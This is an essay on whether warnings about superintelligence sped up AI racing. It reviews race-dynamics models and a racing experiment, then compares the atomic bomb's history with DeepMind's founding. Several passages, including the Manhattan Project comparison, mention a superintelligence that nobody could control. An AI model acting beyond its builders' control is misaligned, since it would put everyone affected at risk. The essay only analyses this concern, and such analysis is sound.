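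Emery-Xu and colleagues remove part of the jump by adding luck. In their model two states with scores *k*₁ and *k*₂ compete, and the chance that the first wins is

exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)).

The number *m* is the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 0, the winner is random. At *m* = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning, and at *m* = 50 it gives more than 99%. As *m* grows without limit, luck disappears and the model becomes the original one.

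At low decisiveness nobody cuts corners, because doing so hardly helps. As decisiveness rises, risk usually rises too, and the effect of information changes. In a worked case with an enmity of 0.9 and μ = 1.44, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below about 6, and more dangerous above it. The safest case is still the one in which no state knows even its own capability, though that is hardly realistic.

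Publicity can help because a state that overestimates its rival may race for no reason. The paper gives the example of intercontinental missiles. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, they had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4.

Warnings can also increase risk by making small leads seem decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that people who expect fast, certain progress will also tend to think that small leads matter, so hype about imminent AI may lead competitors to cut corners unnecessarily. A warning that AGI is close contains the same claim as the hype, whatever its author intended. But people also need time to prepare, so this is a reason to make warnings accurate rather than to withhold them.

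The same paper drops the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. When the loser's tests are dangerous too, each state benefits less from its own caution, and the overall risk goes up. Weak competitors become somewhat more careful, since their choices now matter even if they lose, but not enough to offset the increase.

In a forum summary of the work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager also compare the original model with what labs were doing. They note that the top AI labs regularly published results about their capabilities and still invested significantly in safety research, which the original model would not predict. The explanation may be luck, or it may be concern for reputation, which can lead even fiercely competing carmakers to advertise their airbags. A race model that includes only the gains from skipping precautions will naturally predict that competitors skip them. Emery-Xu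 and colleagues warn readers not to rely too heavily on any single model, including their own.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn over time. In each period, a state can wait, use a safe but less powerful version of the technology, or use a more powerful version that it understands less well. Knowledge arrives partly by chance, so the trailing state can catch up. In the original model, a closer race is always more dangerous when capabilities are public. In this model, a closer race is more dangerous if enmity is moderate or the trailing state is weak, because that state will not use the riskier version until it has caught up. If enmity is high and the trailing state is fairly capable, it uses the riskier version while still behind, and the danger falls when it catches up.

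In their model, making a technology safer can persuade states to deploy a more powerful and more dangerous version of it, which sometimes cancels the benefit or even increases the overall risk. Higher enmity between states never reduces the risk. In a separate model, *The IAEA Solution*, a leader can share other discoveries with a laggard in return for a promise not to pursue a particular technology. When being first brings great rewards, such a deal can prevent a race only if the gap between the two is the right size. Convincing both sides that the prize is enormous may therefore also make it harder for them to negotiate their way out of a race.

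### Why people who fear a disaster may race anyway

A company that fears a disaster may still race, even if it doesn't think it is safer than its rivals. Suppose a safe win is worth 100 to the company, a rival's safe win is worth 0, and a disaster is worth −1,000. Whoever builds AGI has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. Building AGI is then worth 80 − 200, or −120, to the company, so it would prefer that nobody built it. But if a rival is certain to build it otherwise, staying out is worth −200, so the company would rather build it itself.

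Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find this pattern in a model where firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When there are few firms, reaching AGI has a positive expected value for each of them. Above a critical number, firms race even though the expected value is negative. Each additional firm also leads the industry to put a larger share of its resources into speed. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three work, that a disaster would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

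A lab's haste therefore doesn't show that its leaders disbelieve their own warnings. Further warnings may not change what companies do if they only persuade each one that AGI isn't worth the risk. To slow down, a company would also have to believe that its own restraint would affect its rivals. In this model, if one firm convincingly commits to a slower, safer course, the others slow down too.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said, "I think so." Amodei agreed that he would prefer it but doubted that anyone could enforce such an agreement. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange. It models two firms that push a technology forward until each decides to stop for good. A firm continues whatever its rival does when the danger is low compared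 with the profits from going further, but when the danger is high, it wants to stop if and only if its rival stops.

Two competing firms will both stop by a definite point if each can see immediately when the other has stopped, but they may never stop if the news travels slowly enough. Even perfectly rational firms will race until disaster strikes if they suspect strongly enough that their rival is a fanatic who will never stop. So a warning that frightens both firms could fail because neither knows how frightened the other is. Faster detection doesn't always help, since it also tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

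In a second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh allow firms to pause and restart. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the firms are in danger only when the most advanced AI gets ahead of it. When the danger is low, the firms race forever. When it is high, racing forever is impossible, and there is an equilibrium in which the firms keep pace with safety research. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other. On this account, a true warning about the danger could lead firms to stop racing and keep pace with safety research, as long as both believe it. This cooperation is harder to sustain if firms can hide their most capable systems for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

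This seems to contradict the finding that knowing rivals' capabilities is dangerous. Teams in the original model choose their safety level only once, so they can use knowledge of a rival only to calculate how much to undercut it. When firms can react to one another over time, the same knowledge lets them reward restraint and respond to cheating. Real labs make repeated choices, so the later models seem more realistic on this point.

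Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate two reasons labs go too fast: each wants the commercial prize for leading, and each bears only part of the danger it creates. In the main example, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule chosen to maximize their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the risk would be about 4%. Ending the competition for the prize would remove more than 90% of that difference in risk, even if the labs still ignored the danger they posed to one another.

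This result partly reflects how Gan set up the example, though if it were right, warnings that make the prize look bigger would do a great deal of harm. Gan assumed how fast the labs race and then adjusted their sensitivity to the prize until they raced at that speed, so the prize had to account for whatever the other motives did not. The prize's share also depends on the order in which the two motives are removed. Averaged over both orders, the prize explains 65% of the difference, or 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. Gan describes the numbers as a scenario, not estimates.

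Gan also finds that if all the labs published their findings about capabilities at once, they would slow down to the pace of the common rule, since none could then get ahead. Merely knowing how capable a rival is, by contrast, leaves the rival's lead intact.

### An experiment with a simulated race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online, matched them in pairs and had each play a company developing a technology. The final analysis included 338 people. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, or each player won 50 if they tied. A player who won or tied could then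 suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was proportional to the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. People's general attitude to risk, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices either.

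The incentives in the game partly explain this result, which at first seems like bad news for anyone who hopes that warnings will make competitors careful. In a game of nine rounds, the average length, each player gets 59 points if both always choose Safe. If both always choose Unsafe, each can expect about 27 points when the maximum risk is 60%, and only about 7 when it is 90%. But a small cut in safety can win the whole prize, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. A player who chooses Unsafe just once, against a rival who never does, wins it at a risk of only 10%, even in the most dangerous group.

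The other player did seem to matter. People were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so, and those who had fallen behind chose it more often than those who were ahead. The second pattern resembles *Safety Not Guaranteed*, where the laggard gambles. But Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns by exploring the data after their predictions had failed, and they warn against treating them as proof of causation.

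The experiment also differs from an AI race because a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. A reckless player put nobody else in danger and had no reason to fear a rival's recklessness. The prize was the same in every group, so the results can't show whether people cut more corners when they think winning will bring them more power.

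## Did scientists' warnings start the race for the atomic bomb?

The atomic bomb is the best-documented case of how a real government responds when its own scientists warn that an enemy may build a terrible weapon, which models and experiments can't show. People who write about AI cite it constantly. Albert Einstein's August 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might be working on a bomb led directly only to a small committee. The Manhattan Project came more than two years later, after British scientists had worked out that a bomb could be ready in time for the war. In the popular version, which Physics World's *Leo Szilard* repeats, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Einstein to send the warning, and the letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project.

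### Szilard tries to keep a secret

Szilard had been worrying about the bomb since 1933, when he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. If a neutron hitting an atom could release two more neutrons, each of those could hit another atom, and the reaction would multiply until it released enormous energy. He patented the idea in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. But he knew of no element that behaved this way, and British physicists paid him little attention.

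In December 1938 Otto Hahn, a chemist in Berlin, discovered that neutrons can split uranium atoms, a process called fission, and he published almost immediately. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) reports that Enrico Fermi in New York, Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and Robert Oppenheimer in California then each thought of the chain reaction independently within about a week. None of them needed a warning from Szilard to think of it. Nobody yet knew whether each fission released enough neutrons to keep the reaction going.

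Szilard asked the physicists who might find the answer not to publish it. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart reconstructs the campaign from their letters and telegrams. Fermi's first response was "Nuts!", but at a meeting with Szilard and Edward Teller in March 1939, he agreed to go along with the majority. Leading physicists in Britain and a rival group in Washington promised their support.

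Joliot-Curie refused to join the secrecy pact. He disliked secrecy in principle, and he doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as he knew, two refugees had thought up. If others published first, his team might lose the credit and the money to develop nuclear power. A mistaken American news report had also led the team to think the secret was already out. Like Fermi, he believed a bomb was many years away. On 22 April 1939, in an example of the unilateralist's curse, his team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission.

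The paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office that the first country to use the discovery would have an advantage no other could overcome, and the army soon had a secret nuclear project. So German scientists told their government about the strategic advantage without any help from Szilard. Weart thinks Szilard's plan came "within an inch of success". Even if it had succeeded, the delay would probably have been months rather than years, because fission was public and German physicists knew what to look for.

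Szilard did better in 1940, when Fermi reluctantly withheld a measurement showing that graphite could be used to build a reactor. German scientists measured graphite wrongly and relied instead on heavy water from Norway, whose supply the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. But Ord points out that Soviet physicists published an accurate figure for graphite in an American journal that same year, which the Germans don't seem to have noticed. Katja Grace, who also led the survey of AI researchers, studied Szilard's efforts for MIRI. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she concluded that they probably slowed the German program in expectation, but that this may not have mattered much because the program fell far behind for other reasons.

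### What the Einstein letter changed

In the letter, dated 2 August 1939, Einstein told Roosevelt that extremely powerful bombs were conceivable, though not certain, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. He suggested that the government keep in touch with the physicists, secure a supply of uranium and help speed up the experiments. Roosevelt responded in October by setting up the Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. Its first budget for experiments was $6,000.

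The scientists who gave the warning had little standing in Washington. In August 1940 an army intelligence officer advised against employing Szilard or Fermi on secret work. The New York Review of Books quotes the officer's report, which describes Szilard as "very pro-German", although Szilard was terrified of the Germans.

The historian Alex Wellerstein told Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), that the letter hardly affected when the bomb was made. Roosevelt's adviser Alexander Sachs already knew about fission and used the letter to get the president's attention. Wellerstein suspects that if the committee had never existed, the navy or another part of the government would soon have formed a similar one. He concedes that this is speculation, and that the committee may have kept some scientists working on uranium who would otherwise have gone to other war work.

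Ord gives Szilard more credit than Wellerstein does, saying he played the largest role in getting the US government involved. The two views are compatible because the government could be involved for years without trying to build a bomb. Ord himself describes the committee as badly run and short of resources. Wellerstein writes that by 1941 the Americans had concluded that reactors were probably feasible but that a bomb would be too difficult to justify the effort. Officials had heard that a bomb would be powerful and that Germany might want one, but they did not expect anyone to finish one in time.

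### The finding that a bomb was feasible

The amount of uranium a bomb needed was therefore crucial. In May 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin published an estimate of 44 tons, or 13 tons with a surrounding layer to reflect neutrons back. No aircraft could carry that much. In February 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who had fled the Nazis and were working in Britain, estimated that a bomb made only of uranium-235 and set off by fast neutrons would need "a pound or two". Uranium-235 is the rare form of uranium that splits most easily.

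Their memorandum to the British government was also a warning. Frisch and Peierls wrote that no shelter would protect people on a large scale if Germany had such a weapon, and that the best reply was to threaten Germany with a similar one. They therefore wanted production to start as soon as possible, even if Britain never meant to attack with the bomb. Frisch later said he hadn't kept quiet because the country was at war, the idea was "reasonably obvious", and some German scientists had very probably had it too.

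This is the argument for joining the race, and Frisch seems to have been wrong that the idea was obvious. Scientists in the American program did not consider a fast-neutron uranium bomb for two years, until the British told them about it. According to Ord, the evidence suggests that the Germans never considered one, although Soviet physicists did. Someone who has just had an idea can easily overestimate how soon others will have it. But Frisch could not have checked what the Germans knew, and underestimating them might have been fatal.

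The memorandum led Britain to set up the MAUD committee, which reported in July 1941. Its members thought that Britain could not easily build a bomb in wartime but that the United States could, and that the material for the first one might be ready by the end of 1943. They sent the report to Washington, where Briggs filed it without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British program, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. He won over Ernest Lawrence, a leading physicist at Berkeley, and the case for a bomb soon reached Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research for Roosevelt. Bush had helped hold the work back, but he now took control of it and pushed it forward. Szilard later said that if Congress gave a medal to "meddling foreigners", Oliphant should be the first to receive it.

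Roosevelt approved a larger effort in October 1941, two months before Pearl Harbor, so America's entry into the war cannot explain that decision. It may explain some of how large the effort later became. In September 1942 General Leslie Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project and got it top priority for materials. The government spent $15 million on the bomb in the three years before that and $1.8 billion in the three years after.

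The MAUD committee estimated in its report that a plant able to make ten bombs a year would cost $20 million, but the American plants cost more than 40 times as much. The first uranium bomb also contained 64 kilograms of uranium, while the committee had expected 10 kilograms of uranium-235. If the British had known the true cost, Washington might have hesitated longer.

The Einstein letter and the British work both warned about Germany, so the warning alone cannot explain why their effects differed. The British work also included a design and a date. Bush would have had little reason to spend the money without them, but he might also have ignored the calculation if there had been no Hitler. Governments pursued the bomb because they were afraid and the calculation persuaded them that they could build it.

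### Racing against a program that had stalled

Germany had a real program and a head start in political support. Its scientists worked out in July 1940 that a bomb could use the element now called plutonium, and in April 1942 their experimental reactor produced more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before an American one did. But in early 1942 the German army decided the research would not yield a weapon in time and gave up control of it. Hitler decided against a crash program that June, according to Belfield and Ruhl's *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). The physicists and Hitler's armaments minister, Albert Speer, expected a bomb to take three or four years, and other weapons needed the materials and workers. Small-scale research continued until the end of the war.

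The American bomb program became enormous just as the German one became modest. The Allies did not know this, and Ord finds it puzzling that they spied so little on the program they feared most. In 1943 some leading American scientists feared that Germany might poison Allied food with radioactive material, so they began studying how to do the same. They dropped the idea after deciding that the Germans were unlikely to try it. Here ignorance of a rival made people behave more dangerously, whereas in the model of Armstrong and colleagues it makes them behave more safely.

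Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) claims that British intelligence had signs by the summer of 1942 that the German work was only exploratory, and did not tell the Americans. Even if that is true, a few signs would hardly have proved there was no danger, and Roosevelt had already approved the larger effort. Preston (2017) writes that the Allies remained uncertain until shortly before Germany surrendered. Groves had ordered a mission called Alsos to follow the advancing armies and investigate. In November 1944 its members captured papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb.

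By then the project had spent most of its money, including just over half its total budget in 1944. Its workforce had peaked at about 125,000 that June. The United States was still fighting Japan, and its leaders hoped the bomb would make an invasion unnecessary. Some also wanted to impress the Soviet Union. According to Szilard, James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, said Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. Ord calls this a terrible reason to use the bomb.

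Joseph Rotblat stopped working on the bomb at Los Alamos at the end of 1944, after he learned that Germany had given up on building one. He later recalled his shock in March of that year when Groves said over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Few others at the laboratory questioned whether to continue, according to CERN Courier. Most had joined because of Germany, but by 1944 they had little doubt that the bomb would work, and they were racing to finish it before the war ended.

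Belfield and Ruhl consider the Manhattan Project a mistaken race, like the later American rush to close a missile gap that did not exist. But they think the scientists, given how little they knew, were right to recommend it in 1942. Ord agrees that it was a reasonable way to keep Hitler from having the only bomb. He adds that Germany could have afforded one, since it spent more on its V-2 rockets than the Americans spent on the project. Einstein said after the war that he "would have done nothing" had he known that the Germans would fail.

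The Manhattan Project also helped another competitor, the Soviet Union, build the bomb sooner. By common estimates, its spies copied enough of the work to save the country one or two years, and it tested its first bomb in 1949. According to the essay *Reflections on making the atomic bomb*, the bomb would have come several years later without the Manhattan Project, but several countries would probably have built it at about the same time. Nobody can test that claim, but it suggests that a delay could have changed who had the bomb first as well as when.

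### How secrecy gave the secret away

By the middle of 1940, American physicists were submitting papers on fission to a committee of their colleagues, who held back anything sensitive. The system grew partly out of Szilard's campaign. It kept other countries from seeing useful results, but it also left a gap in the published research that a careful reader could notice.

Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, looked through Western journals in early 1942 for responses to his work on fission. He found none, and the leading nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on the subject. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin in April to urge a Soviet one. Ord dates the first such Soviet suspicions to 1940.

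Flyorov's letter was not Stalin's only source. The Soviet spy John Cairncross had sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report in September 1941. The Soviet program expanded in 1942 but still had only about 20 scientists a year later. It expanded again immediately after Hiroshima, which proved that a bomb could work. The Soviets could learn from the missing papers that the Americans thought the subject important, but not how to build the weapon.

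A change to the American government's public report on the project, released in August 1945, had a similar effect. Officials had accidentally left in a sentence about a problem that can shut down a reactor, and they removed it from the next edition. Soviet readers compared the two editions sentence by sentence and concluded from the deletion that the problem was important.

### How well does the comparison with AI hold?

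The physicists asked their governments to act. Einstein wanted faster research, and Frisch and Peierls wanted production to begin. Bostrom, and Yudkowsky in his later writing, called for safety and caution, but some of their readers decided to build AI themselves. Altman, for example, suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" to Musk in 2015, and others have since proposed a national one. So to speed up the race, a warning about AI has to lead someone to do what its author did not recommend, and we can't learn from the history of the bomb how often that happens.

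The people giving the warnings didn't supply the essential science in either case. Hahn was not looking for a weapon when he found fission, and the researchers who developed modern machine learning mostly weren't responding to fears of extinction. But by 1940 physicists could calculate roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, while in 2010 nobody could calculate what AGI would require. The early warnings about AI were therefore more like Szilard's in 1934, when he had an idea but knew of no element that would make it work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, also likens people who took AGI seriously early on to Szilard, whose alarm others at first dismissed, in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*.

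Szilard failed to interest a buyer in the 1930s, whereas DeepMind found investors in 2010, most likely because of the difference in cost. Only a government could pay for an atomic bomb, and the American government did so during a world war, spending 0.4% of national output at the peak. An AI company could start with a few founders and one rich person willing to risk the money. The Einstein letter's small effect is therefore weak evidence that warnings about AI also had a small effect, because starting an AI company required convincing far fewer people. The comparison is closer once a lab needs billions of dollars, since large investors will want evidence, as Bush did, that the technology can be built.

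The first AI labs also had no enemy like Hitler. Ord hoped in 2022 that AI would avoid the dynamics of an arms race because the world was not on the brink of total war and AI is not in itself a weapon. If countries come to fear one another's AI, mistakes like those of the 1940s may be easier to make. Belfield and Ruhl warn that software is harder to inspect than missiles. They cite the AI expert Missy Cummings, who argues that a country could fake progress and lead others to chase abilities that nobody has.

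The physicists' later experience is a warning to anyone who joins a race to make it safer. In July 1945 Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had first had a chance to surrender knowing the full terms. Byrnes opposed the petition, and it never reached Truman. Groves fired many of the signers. Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, reviews a report by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis on why the scientists had so little influence. Langosco is not fully convinced by its strongest claim, that only the person who makes a decision can reliably affect it, but accepts that advisers need to understand the institutions they work in. Company founders have more power than Szilard had, at least until investors or governments take over.

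The greatest difference between the bomb and AI is that a superintelligence could act on its own. Frisch and Peierls reasoned that an Allied bomb might deter Hitler from using a German one, so building it was a defense. That reasoning applies to AI only if the owner can control it, because a superintelligence that nobody can control is no defense against a rival's.

The Manhattan Project did briefly face a danger of this kind. In the summer of 1942, Teller realized that the heat of an explosion might set off a reaction in the air or the oceans and burn the whole world. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, recalled thinking it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to take that chance. More calculations convinced the scientists that it could not happen, and they carried on.

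Ord doubts that the project's physicists should have been so confident, because wartime secrecy kept outsiders from checking their work. In 1954, with more time and knowledge, scientists at Los Alamos expected a hydrogen bomb to explode with a force of 5 megatons. The explosion was three times as powerful because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing. The physicists of 1942 at least had equations for the danger they feared, but none exist that would show whether a superintelligence will obey the people who build it.

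## What did superintelligence writers contribute to the founding of DeepMind?

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI, with about $2 million from an American venture fund. They needed no war or government to get started. Deep learning had not yet had its first great success, and most AI researchers dismissed forecasts of human-level machines. Because there were so few other reasons to attempt AGI then, any influence superintelligence writers had should be easiest to see here. They could have given the founders the idea, introduced them to an investor or supplied the money, though someone else might have done each of these things if they had not.

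### How Legg came to expect superintelligence

Around 2000 Legg was a software engineer working for Ben Goertzel, whose New York company was trying to build a thinking machine. Yudkowsky gave a talk there that year, and Legg has credited it with making him take superintelligence seriously. But Legg was also reading Ray Kurzweil. He told TIME in 2023 that Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* had led him, more than two decades earlier, to expect a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, a forecast he had not changed since.

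Without Yudkowsky's talk, Legg would still have had a boss who wanted to build AGI and a book with a forecast of when it would arrive. He took his own forecast seriously enough to begin a doctorate in Lugano, Switzerland, in 2003 under Marcus Hutter, an AI theorist whom he later recruited to DeepMind. His thesis, "Machine Super Intelligence", won a prize and was largely about how to define and measure intelligence mathematically. Legg and Goertzel also popularized the term "artificial general intelligence", which Legg thought of in 2002, unaware that the physicist Mark Gubrud had used it in 1997. In Jonathan Despres's undated *Interview with Shane Legg*, Legg listed the safety of advanced AI among his interests, but only after financial markets and two kinds of machine learning.

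Zack Davis, a rationalist blogger, doubts that Kurzweil could have had the same effect on everyone else. In a 2025 letter to Cade Metz, a *New York Times* reporter who was writing a book on the subject, Davis argued that Yudkowsky had influenced the people behind the AI labs, while Kurzweil had not, because Yudkowsky also wrote about how to reason well. In Davis's view, this made Yudkowsky credible to people used to the language of science and technology, whereas Kurzweil's visions of immortality and nanotechnology reminded them of religion.

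This may explain Yudkowsky's later influence, but it doesn't fit Legg, who took his forecast from Kurzweil years before Yudkowsky wrote his best-known essays on reasoning. Michael Vassar, who once ran Yudkowsky's institute, remembers Kurzweil as "the big name" of those years and Yudkowsky as "this weirdo". Someone could easily have become interested in superintelligence around 2000 without Yudkowsky, though he would probably have heard less about the danger.

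### Yudkowsky promoted AI before he warned about it

Yudkowsky's talk may not have been a warning, since in 2000 he still wanted to hasten the Singularity. By 2008 he thought superintelligence might kill everybody. Legg wrote on Yudkowsky's early mailing list and later commented on his LessWrong articles, so he encountered both views.

*Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023) transcribes part of an Oxford Union talk in which Thiel, an early donor to the institute, remembers it as enthusiastic about AI. He recalls its message as "we need to progress faster", while being "a little bit careful". He says he noticed only around 2015 that its members were no longer pushing AI. In April 2022 Yudkowsky announced that humanity would not solve the alignment problem and should aim to "die with slightly more dignity", which confirmed Thiel's suspicion that they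 now wanted to slow AI down.

Thiel noticed the change late, since the warnings had been in print for years by 2015. His memory may also exaggerate the contrast, because he now disapproves of the institute. But if he is even roughly right about what he believed at the time, then when his fund invested in DeepMind in 2010, he still thought of Yudkowsky's circle as people who wanted AI sooner, so it is hard to describe his investment as a response to a warning.

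### The lecture that brought Legg and Hassabis together

By 2009 Legg was giving warnings himself. He was a researcher at University College London, where he met Hassabis that year. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a book about Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), says that a lecture Legg gave in 2009 "caused the foundation of DeepMind". In Mallaby's account to Tim Ferriss in *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis* (2026), Legg argued that better algorithms, more data and faster computers would produce superintelligence by 2030, then said with an excited smile that it would do things people could not control. When someone in the audience objected that he had offered no remedy, Legg repeated the question, "How do we stop it?", and giggled.

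Mallaby thinks Legg laughed because the end of humanity is too absurd to contemplate. The lecture shows that Legg believed in the danger before DeepMind existed. His better-known remark on LessWrong doesn't establish this, because he made it in 2011, after the company was founded. But the lecture doesn't show that he founded DeepMind because of the danger. If his main aim had been to prevent a disaster, he would probably have had more to say about how to prevent it.

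Legg later took up the problem and led the DeepMind team that works on keeping AGI under control. He also talked to job applicants about how soon AGI might arrive and what could go wrong. He told TIME that many people found such talk "completely bonkers", and that he wanted to see how comfortable each applicant was with it. Lila Ibrahim, the company's chief operating officer, says her conversations with Legg made her worry about her children's future, but she still took the job. Legg's warnings probably helped select staff who believed AGI was coming and were willing to help build it.

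In 2023 Legg saw a 70% chance that he and others would work out how to control AGI by 2028. If we treat this as independent of his forecast for human-level AI, he was accepting a 15% chance that it would arrive by 2028 with the control problem unsolved. Yudkowsky would put the danger far higher. Legg believed the argument that AGI is coming and will be powerful, but he thought controlling it was "doable".

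### Would Hassabis have built AI anyway?

Hassabis needed much less persuading. According to Mallaby, he had been determined to build powerful AI since he was about 17. He turned 17 in 1993, five years before Yudkowsky declared his allegiance to the Singularity. In his late teens he read Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* and concluded that a big enough computer could do whatever a brain can. Thiel told Mallaby that founders like Hassabis tend to have one company in them, and that Hassabis would happily have built AGI at a university if a university could have managed it.

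Mallaby claims both that Legg's lecture caused DeepMind's founding and that Hassabis "would've done AI anyway". Both can be true if the lecture affected when Hassabis pursued AI and with whom. Without Legg, he might have looked longer for a partner, or chosen one less interested in superintelligence.

Much of the evidence for Hassabis's early ambition comes from Hassabis himself. The Council on Foreign Relations says in *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis* that the book draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with him. Before one of their first meetings, Hassabis asked Mallaby to read *Ender's Game*, a novel about a boy who saves humanity from aliens, and then told him that this was how he saw himself. Someone who sees himself that way may remember forming his purpose earlier, and holding it more firmly, than he did. Still, he designed computer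 games and then studied the brain before DeepMind, which fits his account.

The superintelligence writers may have had more influence on how Hassabis planned to build AGI. A LessWrong *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine* quotes Mallaby as saying that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd" but shared its belief in a "singleton", Bostrom's word for a single world power with no serious rival. Hassabis imagined gathering the best scientists at a secluded research center to build safe superintelligence together, as the Manhattan Project had gathered its physicists at Los Alamos.

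The plan was meant to avoid a race, but it worked only if everyone else with the talent or the money agreed to join or stay out. It also gave Hassabis a reason to start early, since the best scientists would be easiest to recruit before anyone else was hiring them. Once a second lab appeared, the only option left under the plan was to try to stay ahead.

### The introduction to Thiel

In 2010 Hassabis and Legg both spoke at Yudkowsky's Singularity Summit. LittleSis, a database of connections among powerful people, records that Thiel paid for the conference and that Hassabis met him there. Keach Hagey, Altman's biographer, reports that Yudkowsky introduced them, while The Spectator says only that he "played a role". In Torres's account for Salon, Hassabis followed Thiel back to his mansion after the conference and asked him for money. These accounts are compatible, since Yudkowsky could have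 introduced the two men at the conference and Hassabis could have asked for money later at the house.

Hassabis might have reached Thiel some other way. Few rich people in 2010 were known to care about AGI, so any founder looking for such a backer would have come across Thiel's name fairly soon. Thiel's venture firm, Founders Fund, was also looking for people like Hassabis. Luke Nosek, one of its partners, had backed Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX and wanted to find the next Musk, and Hassabis was on the West Coast trying to raise money.

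But a stranger from London with no product would have struggled to get a hearing. According to Mallaby, the other partners regarded London as hopelessly remote from the technology business. Hassabis was an invited speaker at the Summit, so he could meet Thiel there in front of an audience that already took AGI seriously. If he had missed that chance, the delay could have been a few months or much longer, depending on whether he found another way to reach Nosek.

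### Who paid for DeepMind, and why

The sources disagree about the size of the first investment in DeepMind. Torres gives $1.85 million and Hagey $2.25 million, while Mallaby says Founders Fund paid $2 million for half the company. Any of these sums was small for a venture fund, so Hassabis had to persuade only one firm to take a modest risk.

He did it mainly by winning over Nosek. According to Mallaby, Nosek was so enthusiastic that he offered to fly to London for the board meetings. Thiel was interested but more detached. At most venture firms the partners vote on investments, and a few doubters can stop a deal. Thiel thought this led to mediocre portfolios, so he let a partner with enough conviction go ahead alone. DeepMind could well have lost a partner vote. Thiel's rule was the opposite of what Bostrom and his colleagues recommend, which is to imagine a vote before taking a risky step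 that others oppose.

None of this suggests that Founders Fund invested out of fear. According to the LessWrong review, Thiel was comfortable with DeepMind in 2010 partly because hardly anyone else believed in it. AGI's lack of respectability was therefore part of the attraction for him, so the argument that warnings help AGI by making it respectable doesn't fit this investment. His later remarks also suggest that fear wasn't his motive. Gizmodo reports that in a recorded lecture he described the Antichrist of the 21st century as someone "like Greta or Eliezer" (the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky) who wants to stop all science.

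Jaan Tallinn is the early DeepMind investor whom Yudkowsky's warnings most plausibly influenced. Tallinn has said that his fund did not invest in the first round, joined the second and third, and ended up with about 1% of DeepMind, although people often name him alongside Thiel as if the two had launched the company together. His money may have helped the company grow, but DeepMind already existed, and other investors would probably have bought his small stake if he had not.

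Thiel's money was harder to replace in 2010. Before then, David Gammon, an eccentric financier who told Mallaby that AGI was about "finding God's algorithm", was the closest Hassabis had come to a serious investor. Gammon's interest had nothing to do with extinction, but he had not committed himself, and a firm that decided by vote would probably have turned Hassabis down. Without Founders Fund, Hassabis might have had to start with less money or wait.

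Hassabis might not have had to wait very long for a first backer. According to the review, by late 2012 Thiel no longer wanted to invest because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer finds the second complaint bizarre for 2012. The first is more informative, because a company becomes too expensive for one investor when others are willing to pay more. Founders Fund still invested in the third round, but backed out of leading it at the last minute. AlexNet had also just shown what neural networks could do, so if Hassabis had still been looking for his first backer, he would have found investors much more willing to listen.

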